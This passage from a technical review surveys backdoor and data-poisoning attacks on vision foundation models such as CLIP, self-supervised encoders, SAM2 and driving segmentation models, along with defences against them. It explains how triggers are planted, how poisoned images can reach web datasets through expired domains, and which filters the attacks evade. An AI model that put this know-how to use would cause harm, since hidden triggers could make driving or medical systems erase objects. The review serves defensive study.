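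## Experiments that poison only the training data

An attacker who only supplies data needs poisoned examples that will teach the model the trigger during someone else's ordinary training. Pretrained encoders are an attractive target because developers often collect millions of training images without looking at each one.

### Matched images and captions

CLIP and similar models learn from images with captions. An image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ produce embeddings of the same length, and contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together while pushing mismatched ones apart. For a batch of $N$ images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, the loss is

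$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i), g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\cos(f(x_i), g(t_j))/\tau\big)},$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalises a wrong match. CLIP adds the same loss with the roles of image and text exchanged.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger on images of many different things and gives them all captions about the target, such as basketball. The images have only the trigger in common, so the easiest way to match them with their captions is to move the embedding of any image with the trigger towards "basketball". Training could also reduce the loss by changing the text embeddings instead of the image encoder. Varied captions make this less likely, because training would have to change the embedding of every caption.

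Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested backdoor poisoning on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 300 image-caption pairs (0.01%) gave an attack success rate of about 50%. The models classified images "zero-shot", by comparing an image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", without any downstream training. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall measurably. The embeddings of two images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

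The same study also tested a non-backdoor attack, which uses no trigger and affects only one image, chosen in advance. Three poisoned pairs were enough to make the model misclassify that image in 40% of trials.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. The backdoor sometimes worked in zero-shot classification but not in a classifier trained on the frozen encoder. Carlini and Terzis could not explain this difference, which matters for pathology because developers there usually train their own classifier or slide aggregator.

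### Images without labels

When the training set contains only images, the attacker has no label or caption to falsify. Many self-supervised methods randomly crop and recolour each image to make two versions, called views, and train the encoder to give both views similar embeddings. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* by adding the trigger to genuine pictures of the target class. If the trigger appears only on pictures of Rottweilers, the encoder can learn it as another sign of a Rottweiler. A small coloured square is also easier to recognise than a dog because it looks almost the same in every view.

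They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes, and put the trigger on half the pictures of one class (about 650 images, or 0.5% of the set). They then trained a classifier on the frozen encoder with clean labelled images and added the trigger to 4,950 test images from the other 99 classes.

Classifiers on clean encoders gave the target answer for at most 0.5% of these images. With poisoned encoders, the share averaged over ten target classes was 9% for the training method MoCo v2, 17% for MSF and 29% for BYOL. It varied widely between classes. With BYOL, it was 6% for "vacuum cleaner" and 74% for "gas mask". Each class had its own trigger, so the class or the trigger could explain the difference.

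The attack succeeded on only 1.7% of images with a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image and doesn't compare views. Saha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, the training method and their fine-tuning of this whole model for classification. A later experiment makes the training method the more likely reason. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned an encoder of the same architecture that had learned by comparing views, and the attack still succeeded on about 14% of images.

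An attacker can target a category that is absent from the original training set. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned pictures of one kind of food to ImageNet-100, then used the resulting encoder to classify 101 dishes. When the trigger was present, the classifier labeled about 63% of pictures of other dishes as the target food, compared with 0.6% for a clean encoder. An attacker who knows what users are likely to build can therefore poison a general image collection to target that task.

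### Noisy Alignment

These attacks were still much weaker than BadEncoder, whose maker controls the training. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, explain the gap by splitting the embedding of a triggered image into two parts. Let $u$ be the embedding of a target-class image, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the embedding of, say, a panda with the trigger. Then

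$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v \cdot u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how far the embedding points towards the target, and $v_\perp$ contains everything else, including the panda. Earlier attacks mainly increase $\alpha$, because the trigger appears next to the target in the training images, but they don't teach the encoder to ignore the panda. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, reducing the length of $v_\perp$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the similarity from 0.71 to 0.98.

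Noisy Alignment builds each poisoned image by combining a picture of the target class with a picture of something else that carries the trigger. When random cropping takes one view from each part, ordinary training teaches the encoder to represent the two views similarly. The encoder can do this only by treating the trigger as a sign of the target and suppressing the rest of the picture.

This is compatible with Saha and colleagues' earlier finding that their attack almost stopped working when the trigger could appear in only one of the two views. Both of their views showed the same dog, so the encoder could match them without using the trigger. Noisy Alignment removes this easier solution because the view with the trigger doesn't show the target.

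The table compares attack success rates on ImageNet-100 for four training methods. The attacker poisoned about 650 images in each case, except with BadEncoder, which alters the weights instead. CorruptEncoder places the trigger so that random crops are more likely to pair it with the target. BLTO generates a trigger with a second neural network.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
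| Saha and colleagues | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

With BYOL, BLTO did better than Noisy Alignment, but its trigger works partly as an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the trigger produced the target answer 80% to 90% of the time even with a clean encoder. After correcting for this effect, Chen and colleagues put BLTO's success rates on ImageNet-100 at 23% to 47%.

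Noisy Alignment still succeeded more than half the time with 0.2% of the training images poisoned (about 250). It was weaker when the downstream task used images unlike those in pretraining. Depending on the training method, it succeeded 77% or 84% of the time on other ImageNet classes, but only 43% or 50% of the time on CIFAR-10.

In two other experiments, the stated poisoning rates appear to be ten times too low. In one, the attacker changed 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which is 5%, not 0.5%. In the other, which used images with captions, 250 of 50,000 pairs were poisoned, which is 0.5%, not 0.05%. The attack on captioned images succeeded 99% to 100% of the time when pretrained image-text models were fine-tuned on the poisoned data, and 93.1% of the time when a model was trained on that data from scratch. The model trained from scratch classified only 16.2% of ordinary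 images correctly, which is too few for practical use.

### The chest X-ray study

Medical images with matching reports are scarce, so some developers pair images with text by diagnosis. MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays, treats an image labelled "pneumonia" as a match for any text with that label, even if the text describes another patient. One wrong label does more damage in MedCLIP than in CLIP, because it matches the image with every text in the batch about the wrong diagnosis.

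*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a backdoor based on such false matches. The main result is a 99% attack success rate with only 0.05% of the data misaligned. However, the attack did not rely on poisoned data alone, because the attacker first altered MedCLIP's weights to separate the embeddings of images with and without the trigger.

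The 0.05% figure is also doubtful. The main text gives the poisoned share as 0.5% in one place and 5% in another, while the appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2. The attack algorithm uses these proportions as probabilities of poisoning an image, so they would mean 5% to 20%. One of the experiments with a 99% success rate used the highest setting.

False labels alone worked well in some tests but not in others. With a square patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time on X-rays labelled for Covid-19, but 51% and 34% of the time on X-rays labelled for pneumonia, depending on the encoder's architecture. The pneumonia test had two classes of equal size, so a trigger with no effect could produce similar numbers. A faint change spread over the whole image succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases on both datasets, but accuracy on ordinary images was lower, between 64% and 74%.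 The study doesn't report flip rates and includes no tissue slides.

### How many images a poisoning rate means

Even a small percentage of a large dataset can be many images. The table applies the experiments' poisoning rates to a dataset of 100 million images.

| Poisoning rate | Images in the experiment | Images out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Carlini and Terzis) | 300 of 3 million | 10,000 |
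| 0.2% (Noisy Alignment, lower rate) | about 250 of 127,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.5% (Saha and colleagues, Noisy Alignment) | about 650 of 127,000 | 500,000 |

The attacker would need far fewer poisoned images if their number mattered more than their share of the training set. Carlini and Terzis found some evidence for this. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the set grew beyond a million. If 300 were also enough for 100 million images, the rate would be 0.0003%, but nobody has tested this. In language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers have not shown the same for vision encoders.

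There is less evidence for training on images alone. The attack by Saha and colleagues had almost no effect at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 60 images. On the full ImageNet, they poisoned all roughly 1,300 pictures of Rottweilers, a rate of 0.1%. When other images contained the trigger, the classifier labelled about 2% of them as Rottweilers, but it also labelled many as other breeds of dog. Saha and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

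### Getting poisoned images into a web dataset

Web datasets are often lists of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its images, and later users will download the replacements. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images, for 60 US dollars. That is about 40,000 images, far more than the 300 in the experiment on Conceptual Captions.

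They also described an attack on datasets built from regular snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. An attacker who knows when a snapshot will be taken can edit a page just beforehand, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverts it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages this way if nothing else prevented it. This attack is more useful against language models than against image encoders.

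The 60 dollars was the price of the domains on sale in 2022 and could change. One proposed defence was to publish a checksum for each image, a short code calculated from the file, so that users can discard files that have changed. DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs released in 2023, includes these checksums. But users would also discard images that a website has merely resized, and checksums can't detect images that were already poisoned when the dataset was compiled.

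### Filtering the data and changing the training

Many older filters look for poisoned images within each labelled class, so they need labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, argues that defences for contrastive models should examine the embeddings, because that is where the poison takes effect. PatchSearch, a filter by Tejankar and colleagues, examines embeddings without labels or trusted images.

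The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups images with similar embeddings. In each image it checks, PatchSearch finds the small region that contributes most to the image's place in its group, pastes that region onto other images, and counts how many of them move to the same group. A trigger moves many more images than a piece of ordinary background does. The defender then uses the most suspicious regions to train a classifier, runs it on the whole dataset, and trains a new encoder without the images the classifier flags.

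Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images so that the encoder relies less on any single small region. The table shows the results for an encoder trained with 0.5% of its images poisoned.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Full fine-tuning on the user's task | 13.9% | 72.2% |
| i-CutMix | 4.9% | 75.6% |
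| PatchSearch | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| PatchSearch and i-CutMix | 0.4% | 75.2% |

PatchSearch found about 98% of the poisoned images, and roughly half of the images it removed were harmless. On a dataset without any poison, it removed about 5% of the images and accuracy fell only slightly. It works poorly unless the encoder it uses has learned the backdoor well. For one combination of architecture and training method, the attack was too weak for PatchSearch to find, although it still succeeded on 14% of images. The defenders had to filter the data with a more vulnerable encoder first.

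PatchSearch did much worse against Noisy Alignment. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it removed 38,710 images, about 30% of the dataset, but fewer than half of the poisoned ones. The attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time with MoCo v2 and 77.1% with SimSiam. DeDe, a detector from 2025, found 73% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but only 49% on ImageNet-100, where 43% of the images it flagged were clean. SCAn, an older statistical filter, did no better than random selection in one ImageNet-100 test, flagging 3.7% of the poisoned images and 4.9% of the clean ones.

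Changes to training stopped Noisy Alignment but also lowered accuracy on clean images. When the defender made every random crop cover at least 80% of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, because a crop could no longer show only one of the two combined pictures. Clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%, because the encoder needs varied crops to learn well.

Another option is distillation, in which a new encoder learns to imitate the poisoned one on trusted images. Because none of these images contain the trigger, the new encoder has little opportunity to learn the poisoned encoder's response to it. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as trusted data, Saha and colleagues reduced the success rate of their attack from 34% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5% of the data, accuracy fell to 32.1%. Distillation also reduced the success rate of Noisy Alignment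 to below 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy.

For image-text models, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) proposed CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean pairs. It trains the model to match images with captions and also trains each encoder to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image or text. This weakens the link between trigger and caption, because the image encoder has to rely on the rest of the picture. Its success depends on how the model was pretrained. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues) tested CleanCLIP on models trained on 3 million and 6 million pairs. Even after extensive tuning, it could not remove the backdoor from models whose pretraining had included altered versions of images and texts.

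### Certificates from a vote

All these defences can fail against an attack their designers did not anticipate. A certificate instead proves that no set of poisoned examples below a certain size can change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by dividing the training data into separate shares, training one model on each and combining their predictions by vote. An example's share depends only on its content, so one added example can affect only one model.

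Suppose that seven models classify a tile, and six vote "tumour" while one votes "no tumour". Two poisoned examples can corrupt at most two models, which leaves a majority of four to three for "tumour". Three poisoned examples in three different shares could reverse the result. In general, if the winning answer has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, then $r$ added examples can't change the prediction as long as

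$$n_A - n_B > 2r.$$

The guarantee covers any trigger, but protection against many poisoned examples requires many models. If 300 examples are poisoned, the winning class must lead by more than 600 votes, which takes at least 601 models even if they all agree. Split among 601 models, 100 million images would give each about 166,000, little more than ImageNet-100 contains. A foundation model is useful mainly because it learns from far more data than that. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against only nine added examples.

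Running the models also takes a lot of compute. The largest slide in the dataset of Xu and colleagues has 70,121 tiles, so processing it with 601 encoders would take about 42 million encoder runs. Each encoder would need its own downstream classifier, because the guarantee applies to votes, not embeddings.

### Driving logs and slide archives

Companies that record their own driving data and hospitals that scan their own slides don't download images from expired domains, so an attacker would need access to a contributor, a labelling contractor or the stored files to poison their data. Web attacks can still affect these fields indirectly when a product is built on a general encoder such as CLIP. Attackers can also target the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a model, such as instructions for driving models or the few medical images that the BAPLe attack needs.

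Poisoning a slide archive may take fewer contributions than the percentages suggest. The 171,189 slides that Xu and colleagues used average about 8,000 tiles each. Poisoning 0.01% of the tiles would take about 17 slides (138,000 tiles), and poisoning 0.5% would take about 860 slides. One hospital could supply either number. But tiles from one slide resemble each other much more than photographs from different websites do, and no experiment has tested whether 8,000 tiles from one slide have the same effect as 8,000 unrelated images. The same uncertainty applies to driving logs, where an object beside the road can appear in hundreds of nearly identical frames.

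The defences may not transfer to pathology either. PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects of interest, but a tissue tile often has no single main object, and a trigger that changes the stain can cover the whole tile. Trusted data for distillation may be easier to get from a hospital's own scanner than from the web, but the accuracy losses on ImageNet-100 suggest that distillation would need many slides.

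## Experiments on segmentation models

Because a segmentation model labels individual pixels, a backdoor can remove one pedestrian or tumour region from the output and leave the rest intact. Researchers have tested backdoors in two kinds of segmentation model. Promptable models such as SAM2 outline whatever the user marks, while semantic segmentation models assign every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person.

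### Promptable segmentation

SAM2 outlines an object that the user marks with a point, box or mask, and tracks it through a video. It doesn't name the object, so the same model can outline cars, surgical instruments or cells.

Point, box and mask prompts give the model different amounts of information. A point on a car door could refer to the door or the whole car. A box shows how far the object extends, and a mask shows its exact shape. Zhang and colleagues measured a clean SAM2 model's performance with J&F, which averages the overlap with the true region and the accuracy of the outline, with 1 being a perfect score. The model scored 0.526 with points, 0.729 with boxes and 0.740 with masks.

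Developers have adapted SAM2 for medical images, as BioSAM2 and MedSAM2, and built EdgeTAM, a faster variant that runs on phones. A backdoor in SAM2 could spread to models like these, but nobody has shown this yet. Zhang and colleagues planted their backdoor in each model separately.

### Why older attacks fail on SAM2

The main experiments used an empty mask as the target, which makes the marked object disappear. The researchers first tried four older attacks, including BadNets, on DAVIS, a collection of 150 short videos of general subjects. They put the trigger on 5% of the training frames, paired those frames with empty masks, and trained SAM2 in the ordinary way. Every test frame contained the trigger, and an attack counted as successful on a frame only if the predicted mask was completely empty.

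None of the four attacks had a success rate above 4.0% with point prompts, and all had a rate of 0% with boxes and masks. The clean model also returned an empty mask for 2.1% of frames with point prompts, so the attacks had almost no effect. On LVOS, a collection of 720 longer videos, every success rate was zero.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradients, which show how each training example would change the encoder's weights. Let $g_c$ be the gradient for a clean frame and $g_t$ the gradient for the same frame with the trigger. A small training step of size $s$ on the clean frame changes the loss on the triggered frame by about

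$$\Delta L_t \approx -s\, g_c \cdot g_t .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the result on one frame also improves it on the other, so training does little to make the encoder treat the frames differently. With BadNets, the average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.285, and only 4.8% of pairs were negative. With BadVSFM, Zhang and colleagues' attack, the average was −0.214, and 95.2% of pairs were negative. Maps of the encoder's attention showed that BadVSFM shifted attention to the trigger, while BadNets left it on the same objects as before.

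These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it. BadVSFM trains the encoder to give clean and triggered frames different embeddings, so one would expect their gradients to conflict. A better test is to leave the encoder alone and train only the decoder to return an empty mask when the trigger is present. That version of the attack succeeded on 3.9% of frames with point prompts, which suggests the decoder can't learn the backdoor unless the encoder separates the two kinds of frame first.

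### The two stages of BadVSFM

BadVSFM alters the weights directly. In the first stage, the attacker trains only the image encoder $E$. The two-part objective is nearly the same as in the attacks on general encoders, but it uses squared distances between embeddings instead of cosine similarities.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains the mask decoder $D$. For a prompt $r$ and a target mask $m^*$, the loss is

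$$L_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,r}\, \ell\big(D(E(x+\delta),r),\, m^*\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{x,r} \|D(E(x),r)-D_0(E(x),r)\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the target mask and $D_0$ is the clean reference decoder. Because the loss averages over points, boxes and masks, the decoder learns to return the target mask whichever prompt the user chooses.

The backdoor works mainly through the encoder. With the first stage alone, the attack succeeded on 94.4% of frames with point prompts and 94.5% with box prompts, slightly more than with both stages. The unchanged decoder probably returned an empty mask because it received the embedding of a different image and could not find the marked object in it. But the first stage also worsened results on clean video. With point prompts, the average overlap between predicted and true masks was 0.389, and the second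 stage raised it to 0.556. A developer who reuses only SAM2's image encoder may therefore still inherit the backdoor, although Zhang and colleagues did not test the encoder with a new decoder.

### Results by type of prompt

The table shows attack success rates on DAVIS with four kinds of trigger, again with 5% of the training frames poisoned.

| Trigger | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended texture | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
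| Coloured patch (BadNets) | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
| Change in the image's frequencies (FIBA) | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

The results on LVOS were within about four percentage points of these. The poisoning rate matters less here than when the attacker only supplies data, because an attacker who runs the training can use as many triggered frames as needed.

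Mask prompts resist the attack better because the user's mask in these tests was the object's true outline in the first frame. Even if the trigger corrupts the image embedding, the model still receives the object's position and shape through the prompt. This protection is only partial. When Zhang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 15%, attack success with the patch trigger and mask prompts rose from 48.3% to 74.3%. On BioSAM2, the blended trigger reached 88.6% attack success with mask prompts at the usual 5% poisoning rate.

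Making an object disappear was easier than giving it a chosen shape. When the target was a circle in the middle of the frame, the average overlap between the output and the circle was 42.0% with points, 38.0% with boxes and 14.7% with masks.

Zhang and colleagues also used a leaf, a traffic cone and a baseball as triggers, with success rates between 91.3% and 93.7% for point prompts. They call these real-world triggers, but inserted them into the frames digitally, always in the lower left. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a real cone would work at different distances, in different light or partly hidden behind a car. They also state that mainstream detection methods miss such natural triggers, but all their defence tests used the coloured patch.

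The tests also don't show what happens when a car in traffic passes the trigger in a second or two, because the trigger was present in every frame. SAM2's memory of earlier frames might help it recover the object, or might carry the error into later frames.

The study used general videos, although it cites autonomous driving and digital pathology as reasons for concern. It tested even the medical models, BioSAM2 and MedSAM2, only on DAVIS and LVOS.

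### Quality on clean video

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BadVSFM preserves performance on clean video. On DAVIS, however, the loss is easy to see in the J&F scores.

| Model | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.526 | 0.729 | 0.740 |
| BadVSFM, blended texture | 0.411 | 0.583 | 0.643 |
| BadVSFM, coloured patch | 0.377 | 0.586 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary BadNets poisoning | 0.256 | 0.455 | 0.628 |

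With the patch trigger, the score fell by 28% for points, 20% for boxes and 13% for masks. BadVSFM did less damage than ordinary BadNets poisoning, but SAM2 is public, so a user offered a modified copy could run both models on the same videos and notice the difference. On LVOS, the loss was smaller for points (0.474 to 0.432), and with boxes the backdoored model scored higher than the clean one (0.629 against 0.411).

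The quality scores themselves need some caution. According to the formula in the paper, J&F is the average of the overlap $J$ and a second score, $F$, calculated from the precision and recall of the mask. For a single frame these definitions give

$$F = \frac{2J}{1+J} \ge J,$$

so J&F could never be lower than the average overlap. Yet nearly every reported J&F score is lower. The clean model, for example, has an overlap of 0.642 and a J&F of 0.526 with point prompts. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues calculated $F$ from the outlines, as its description as "contour accuracy" suggests, and printed the wrong formula. Comparisons between models are still informative if they used one method throughout.

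### Four defences against BadVSFM

They then tested four defences on SAM2 with the patch trigger. Fine-tuning retrains the model on clean data, and pruning removes some of the network's channels. Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned examples by their unusual internal features, while STRIP looks for inputs whose output stays suspiciously stable when the image is altered. The table gives the attack's success rate after the strongest version of each defence.

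| Defence | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruning 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% |

No defence reduced any success rate by more than six percentage points, and several rates rose. The paper's text describes the mask result after fine-tuning as an increase, but the rate fell from 48.3% to 44.1%.

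Fine-tuning could also mislead the user, because it raised the J&F score for clean video with point prompts from 0.377 to 0.470, although the score with box prompts fell from 0.586 to 0.485. The average overlap with point prompts was 0.784 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.642 for the clean model. The clean model is therefore a weak baseline for point prompts, and some of the differences in quality may come from differences in training time and data.

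The evidence against fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence against the other three defenses, since the backdoor survived ten passes through the clean data. The pruning test covered only the last convolutional layer, so it gives little evidence about removing channels elsewhere. The study doesn't report how many poisoned frames Spectral Signatures and STRIP caught. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both fail because an empty mask hardly changes, and leave trigger inversion for video to future work.

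### BADSEG and models with fixed classes

An attacker who can't change the model's weights has to rely on poisoned data. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian et al., 2026) studied this case mainly with semantic segmentation models for driving. Its attack, BADSEG, changes the labels of selected pixels in the training images. It can turn cars into road, which hides an obstacle, or road into cars, which adds a false one. It can also turn cars into people or pavement into road.

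The attacker first trains a substitute model on similar images and uses it to choose an effective trigger and a pair of classes whose internal features are close together, since a small change in the features should be easier to teach. The attacker then supplies the poisoned images and has no further influence on training.

On BDD100K, a collection of varied driving scenes, BADSEG changed the predicted labels of 90.5% to 98.4% of the targeted pixels across three models and four kinds of error. These figures match those the study reports for a 20% poisoning rate. At 5%, the rates for one of the models were between 87.9% and 93.5%. Performance on clean images hardly changed in some cases but fell clearly in others. When the attack made the models label cars as people, the average overlap for one of them, PSPNet, was 0.505, compared with 0.589 for a clean PSPNet.

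Success depended heavily on which class the attacker wanted to hide. BADSEG turned 94.3% of car pixels into road, but only 75.0% of pixels showing people, 40.5% of those showing riders and 1.4% of those showing trains. The study attributes the low figure for trains to their rarity in the data, and rarity may also explain part of the other differences. Similarity to the target class seems to matter less, since BADSEG turned cars into sky (92.5%) almost as reliably as into road.

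BADSEG can also be selective. In an instance-level attack, only the car with the trigger on it disappears from the output, and the success rate was 90.8% with one such car in the image. A conditional attack requires both the trigger and another property, such as the car being red. Both kinds would be hard to find by testing because other cars look normal in the output. As with BadVSFM, the triggers were digital, and the study discusses printed ones but doesn't test them on a road.

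Fine-tuning worked better against BADSEG than against BadVSFM. With 10% clean data, it reduced the success rates of BADSEG's six variants from 91–98% to 49–58%. Not every segmentation backdoor is therefore as resistant to fine-tuning as BadVSFM, but the remaining success rates are still far too high for a safety system. Pruning had almost no effect, and STRIP was no better than chance at recognising triggered images.

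### Two different results on SAM2

*Poisoning the Pixels* also reports an attack on the "Segment Anything Model" that uses only poisoned data. Its success rates were 91.3% for distorting masks, 90.8% for erasing them and 91.7% for creating false ones. The model tested was a small version of SAM2, so this seems to contradict the finding that ordinary poisoning fails on SAM2, but the two experiments differ in almost every other respect.

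| | BadVSFM study | BADSEG study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Training and weights | Training data |
| Test images | General videos | Still photographs of chemistry experiments |
| Measure of success for erased objects | Share of frames with a completely empty mask | Share of pixels changed, by the study's general definition |
| Poisoning rate | 5% in the main tests | Not stated for SAM2 |
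| Prompts | Point, box and mask, reported separately | Not stated |
| Quality on clean images | Reported, and lower on DAVIS | Described as preserved, without figures for SAM2 |

The different measures of success could account for much of the gap. Suppose a trigger removes 90% of an object's pixels in every frame. BADSEG's measure gives a success rate of 90%, while BadVSFM's gives 0% because no mask is completely empty. BADSEG also optimises its trigger, and its still images give the model no memory of earlier frames to use. Only a test of both attacks on the same videos with the same measure could show which difference matters most.

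The BadVSFM results therefore show only that four older attacks failed under one strict test, not that SAM2 is safe from poisoned data. The BADSEG result doesn't settle the question either, because the study gives no figures to support its claim that the attack preserved the model's ordinary performance. An attack that ruined this performance could also produce a high success rate.

### Repairing the output with RePAIR

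*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) proposes a defence that corrects the affected pixels without changing the model's weights. It relies on the observation that when a backdoor makes a semantic segmentation model label a car as road, the model's internal features often still resemble those of a car.

They describe the attack as a transfer of probability from the true class $v$ to the target class $t$. If the clean model gives a pixel the probabilities $p_v$ and $p_t$, the trigger changes them to

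$$q_v = p_v - \xi, \qquad q_t = p_t + \xi .$$

The target class becomes more probable than the true class once $\xi > (p_v-p_t)/2$. For a pixel with a probability of 0.8 for car and 0.1 for road, any transfer above 0.35 is enough to change the prediction from car to road. RePAIR is designed to reverse the transfer without knowledge of its size, the trigger or the two classes.

RePAIR starts with a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. In a convolutional network, it averages the internal features for each class and checks which average each pixel resembles most. If many pixels have features resembling those of cars but the model labels them as road, car and road are the likely source and target classes. In a transformer, it combines the evidence from several layers. RePAIR then discards suspicious images from the pool and keeps the rest as references. When a new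 image shows the same mismatch, it moves the features of the affected pixels towards the reference features for cars and runs the remaining layers again. If it can't identify the source and target classes with enough confidence, it leaves the output unchanged.

Brosch and Maag tested eight attacks using Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the four BADSEG attacks on DeepLabV3+, a convolutional model. Segment Cleanse is an older defence that reconstructs possible triggers and retrains the model. The last column is the average overlap on clean images across all eight attacks.

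| Defence | Car to road | Car to person | Road to car | Pavement to road | Clean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.4% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 97.7% | 37.7% |
| Segment Cleanse | 3.3% | 94.2% | 96.9% | 37.0% | 74.1% |
| RePAIR | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 7.9% | 74.5% |

The first row also provides independent confirmation that BADSEG works on driving images. Across all eight attacks, RePAIR reduced the success rate on DeepLabV3+ to between 0.46% and 7.86%. On SegFormer, a transformer, it reduced the rate to zero for six attacks and to at most 0.54% for the other two, while overlap on clean images fell from 75.8% to 72.3%. For ConSeg, an attack triggered by an ordinary object such as a motorcycle, RePAIR reduced the success rate on DeepLabV3+ from 86.2% to 1.5%.

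The repair worked less well on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which a single "background" class covers everything unlabelled. The attacks made models label people as background, and the repair lowered BADSEG's success rate in DeepLabV3+ from 92.1% of pixels to 19.7%. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, none of the attacks exceeded 5% even without a defence, so there was nothing to repair. Brosch and Maag don't establish why the attacks failed there, but BADSEG's high success rates on street scenes may not carry over to other data.

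They also derive a limit on how much of an attack can remain. Let $A$ be the original success rate, $\eta$ the share of successfully attacked pixels that RePAIR misses, $\varepsilon$ the share of located pixels it fails to correct, and $\nu$ the share of pixels that the repair itself wrongly moves to the target class. Then

$$A_{\text{after}} \le A\,\big[\eta + (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\big] + \nu .$$

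With $A = 95\%$, $\eta = 2\%$, $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and $\nu = 0$, at most 4.7% of the attack remains. A user can't calculate this limit for a suspect model because that requires knowing which pixels the attacker changed. The defence depends on the internal features still containing evidence of the true class. If they don't, $\eta$ can approach 1 and the limit rises to the original success rate.

Brosch and Maag did not test SAM2, video, BADSEG's instance-level and conditional attacks, or an attacker who tries to evade RePAIR. SAM2 would be difficult because its masks have no class names from which to build references. BadVSFM also replaces the embedding in its first stage, so the encoder may keep too little information about the original object for RePAIR to restore it.

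## Experiments on driving models

A backdoor in a driving model endangers people only if the wrong output changes how the car moves, and most experiments do not test whether it does. Tests on stored digital images, such as Pre-trained Trojan's on 3D detectors and BadVSFM's on video, show whether a trigger changes the output. Tests on photographs of real objects also show whether the trigger works at different distances, in different light and on a cluttered street. In a closed-loop simulation, each action affects what the model observes next, so an error can grow, correct itself or end in a crash. Tests on a real vehicle add physical sensors, delays and brakes, and perhaps safeguards that a simulator leaves out.

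### Vision-language models that answer driving questions

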